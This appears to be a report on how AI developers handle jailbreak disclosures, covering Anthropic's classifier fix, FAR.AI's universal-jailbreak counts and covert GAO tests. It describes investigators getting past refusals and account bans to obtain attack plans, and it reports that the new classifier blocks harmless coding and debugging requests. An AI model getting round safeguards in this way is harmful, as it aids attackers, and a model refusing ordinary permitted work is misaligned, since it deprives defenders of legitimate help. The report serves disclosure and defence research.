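Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it now sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

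This is good evidence that the reported technique mostly fails. Anthropic targeted a behaviour and not just specific wording, so the classifier probably stops many variants too, but the company gives no figure for them. The 99% figure would also be more informative with the number of attempts behind it. A tester needs 299 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that a fix blocks more than 99% of attempts. If a fix blocked exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the company noticed and banned them.

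CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why one narrow jailbreak justified suspending the model for everyone.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, had said that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and predicted that any attempt would make the model worse for people defending their systems (Kahn). She has since complained on her company's website about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" (Moussouris).

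She has a point, because a programmer securing their own software and a criminal trying to break into it need much the same information. A classifier that sees only a single request can't reliably tell which of them sent it. Whether Anthropic "fixed" the jailbreak therefore depends partly on whether the answers were harmful.

The case shows how quickly a company can get attention for a flaw if its chief executive can call the White House. But other companies might hesitate to copy Amazon, because those that had built products on Fable 5 lost the model overnight. Anthropic could promise only to restore it on the cloud hosts, including Amazon's, "as quickly as possible". A smaller company that depended on the model would have had a strong reason to report the flaw quietly to Anthropic, or not to report it at all.

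Anthropic has since promised to deploy preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity, and to set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It set no deadline for less severe jailbreaks.

### Reports from people with less influence

Academic researchers have often received a much weaker response. Those who reported the attack with imperceptible characters heard little back, but that was early in the history of these products, when fewer companies had a channel for such reports.

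A 2025 case suggests that new reporting channels didn't solve the problem. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University told leading developers about a universal jailbreak. The researchers said that several companies never replied and that others answered that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bug bounty programs.

A developer that doesn't reply to a report might still have added it to its training examples without telling anyone, as OpenAI says it can do with reports about model behaviour. The researchers would have to keep testing the model to find out, and even then a change in the results might come from an unrelated update.

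Developers make firmer promises about ordinary security faults than about jailbreaks. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of vulnerabilities in its systems within three business days and to send updates when it has something to share. Jailbreaks go through a separate channel with no such deadline, so a researcher who reports one may wait indefinitely for an answer that someone reporting a website bug would normally get within a week.

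### Known techniques that still work

In July 2026, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used only techniques that were already public, so the results are also indirect evidence about whether jailbreaks get fixed.

Finding universal jailbreaks didn't always take expertise. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its 1,500 attacks on each model at random, and these produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini. Experts guided the other 500, which produced the rest.

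FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other developers already defend against. SpaceXAI and Google therefore can't easily argue that these weaknesses were unknown or that nobody knows how to address them. Google has less excuse than most, since it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has a large security team. The test is strong evidence that developers fix publicly known weaknesses very unevenly.

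These results can't show what happened to any particular report. The jailbreak techniques came from public sources, so perhaps nobody reported some of them to Google directly. Google may also have blocked a technique when used alone but not in combination with others. And a technique that fails on Claude may never have worked on it, in which case Anthropic had nothing to fix.

FAR.AI sent its full findings to all four companies before publishing and plans to test each major new model, so it could check what a report achieves. It could rerun the 249 successful attacks on the next version of Gemini, along with 249 new combinations of the same techniques. If the old attacks failed and the new ones worked, Google would have blocked the reported attacks but not the techniques behind them. If both failed, the evidence of a fix would be much stronger, though a general improvement in the model could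 produce the same result.

AISI, which had more skill and much better access than FAR.AI, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. But resisting FAR.AI's basic attacks is still very useful, because many would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience to go further.

### Covert tests by the GAO

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026 without telling the companies. The GAO published the results on November 18. According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two of the services to a scenario about an explosive device and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. They bypassed the safeguards of all four and got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

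These results look worse for Anthropic and OpenAI than FAR.AI's, but FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, while the GAO's investigators needed only enough answers to put together one plan. The GAO also tested earlier in the year, probably on older models.

The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between the services. The time needed could also vary with the topic and the user's experience. The GAO's investigators filled out the plans with outside sources and their own knowledge, and MeriTalk reports that OpenAI asked where each detail had come from. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

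The GAO's public report doesn't give companies enough detail to reproduce the jailbreaks it found, so they may be unable to fix them. It describes the scenarios but withholds the prompts and methods, and its detailed findings don't name the services. That is sensible for a report anyone can download, but unless the GAO shares the conversations privately, each company would have to search its own logs for them.

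The tests are also relevant to OpenAI's argument that monitoring and bans would stop people who lack a government tester's access. The investigators triggered safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, but still got what they needed. They were trained and had plenty of time. An ordinary user might have given up after losing an account, but a determined attacker probably wouldn't.
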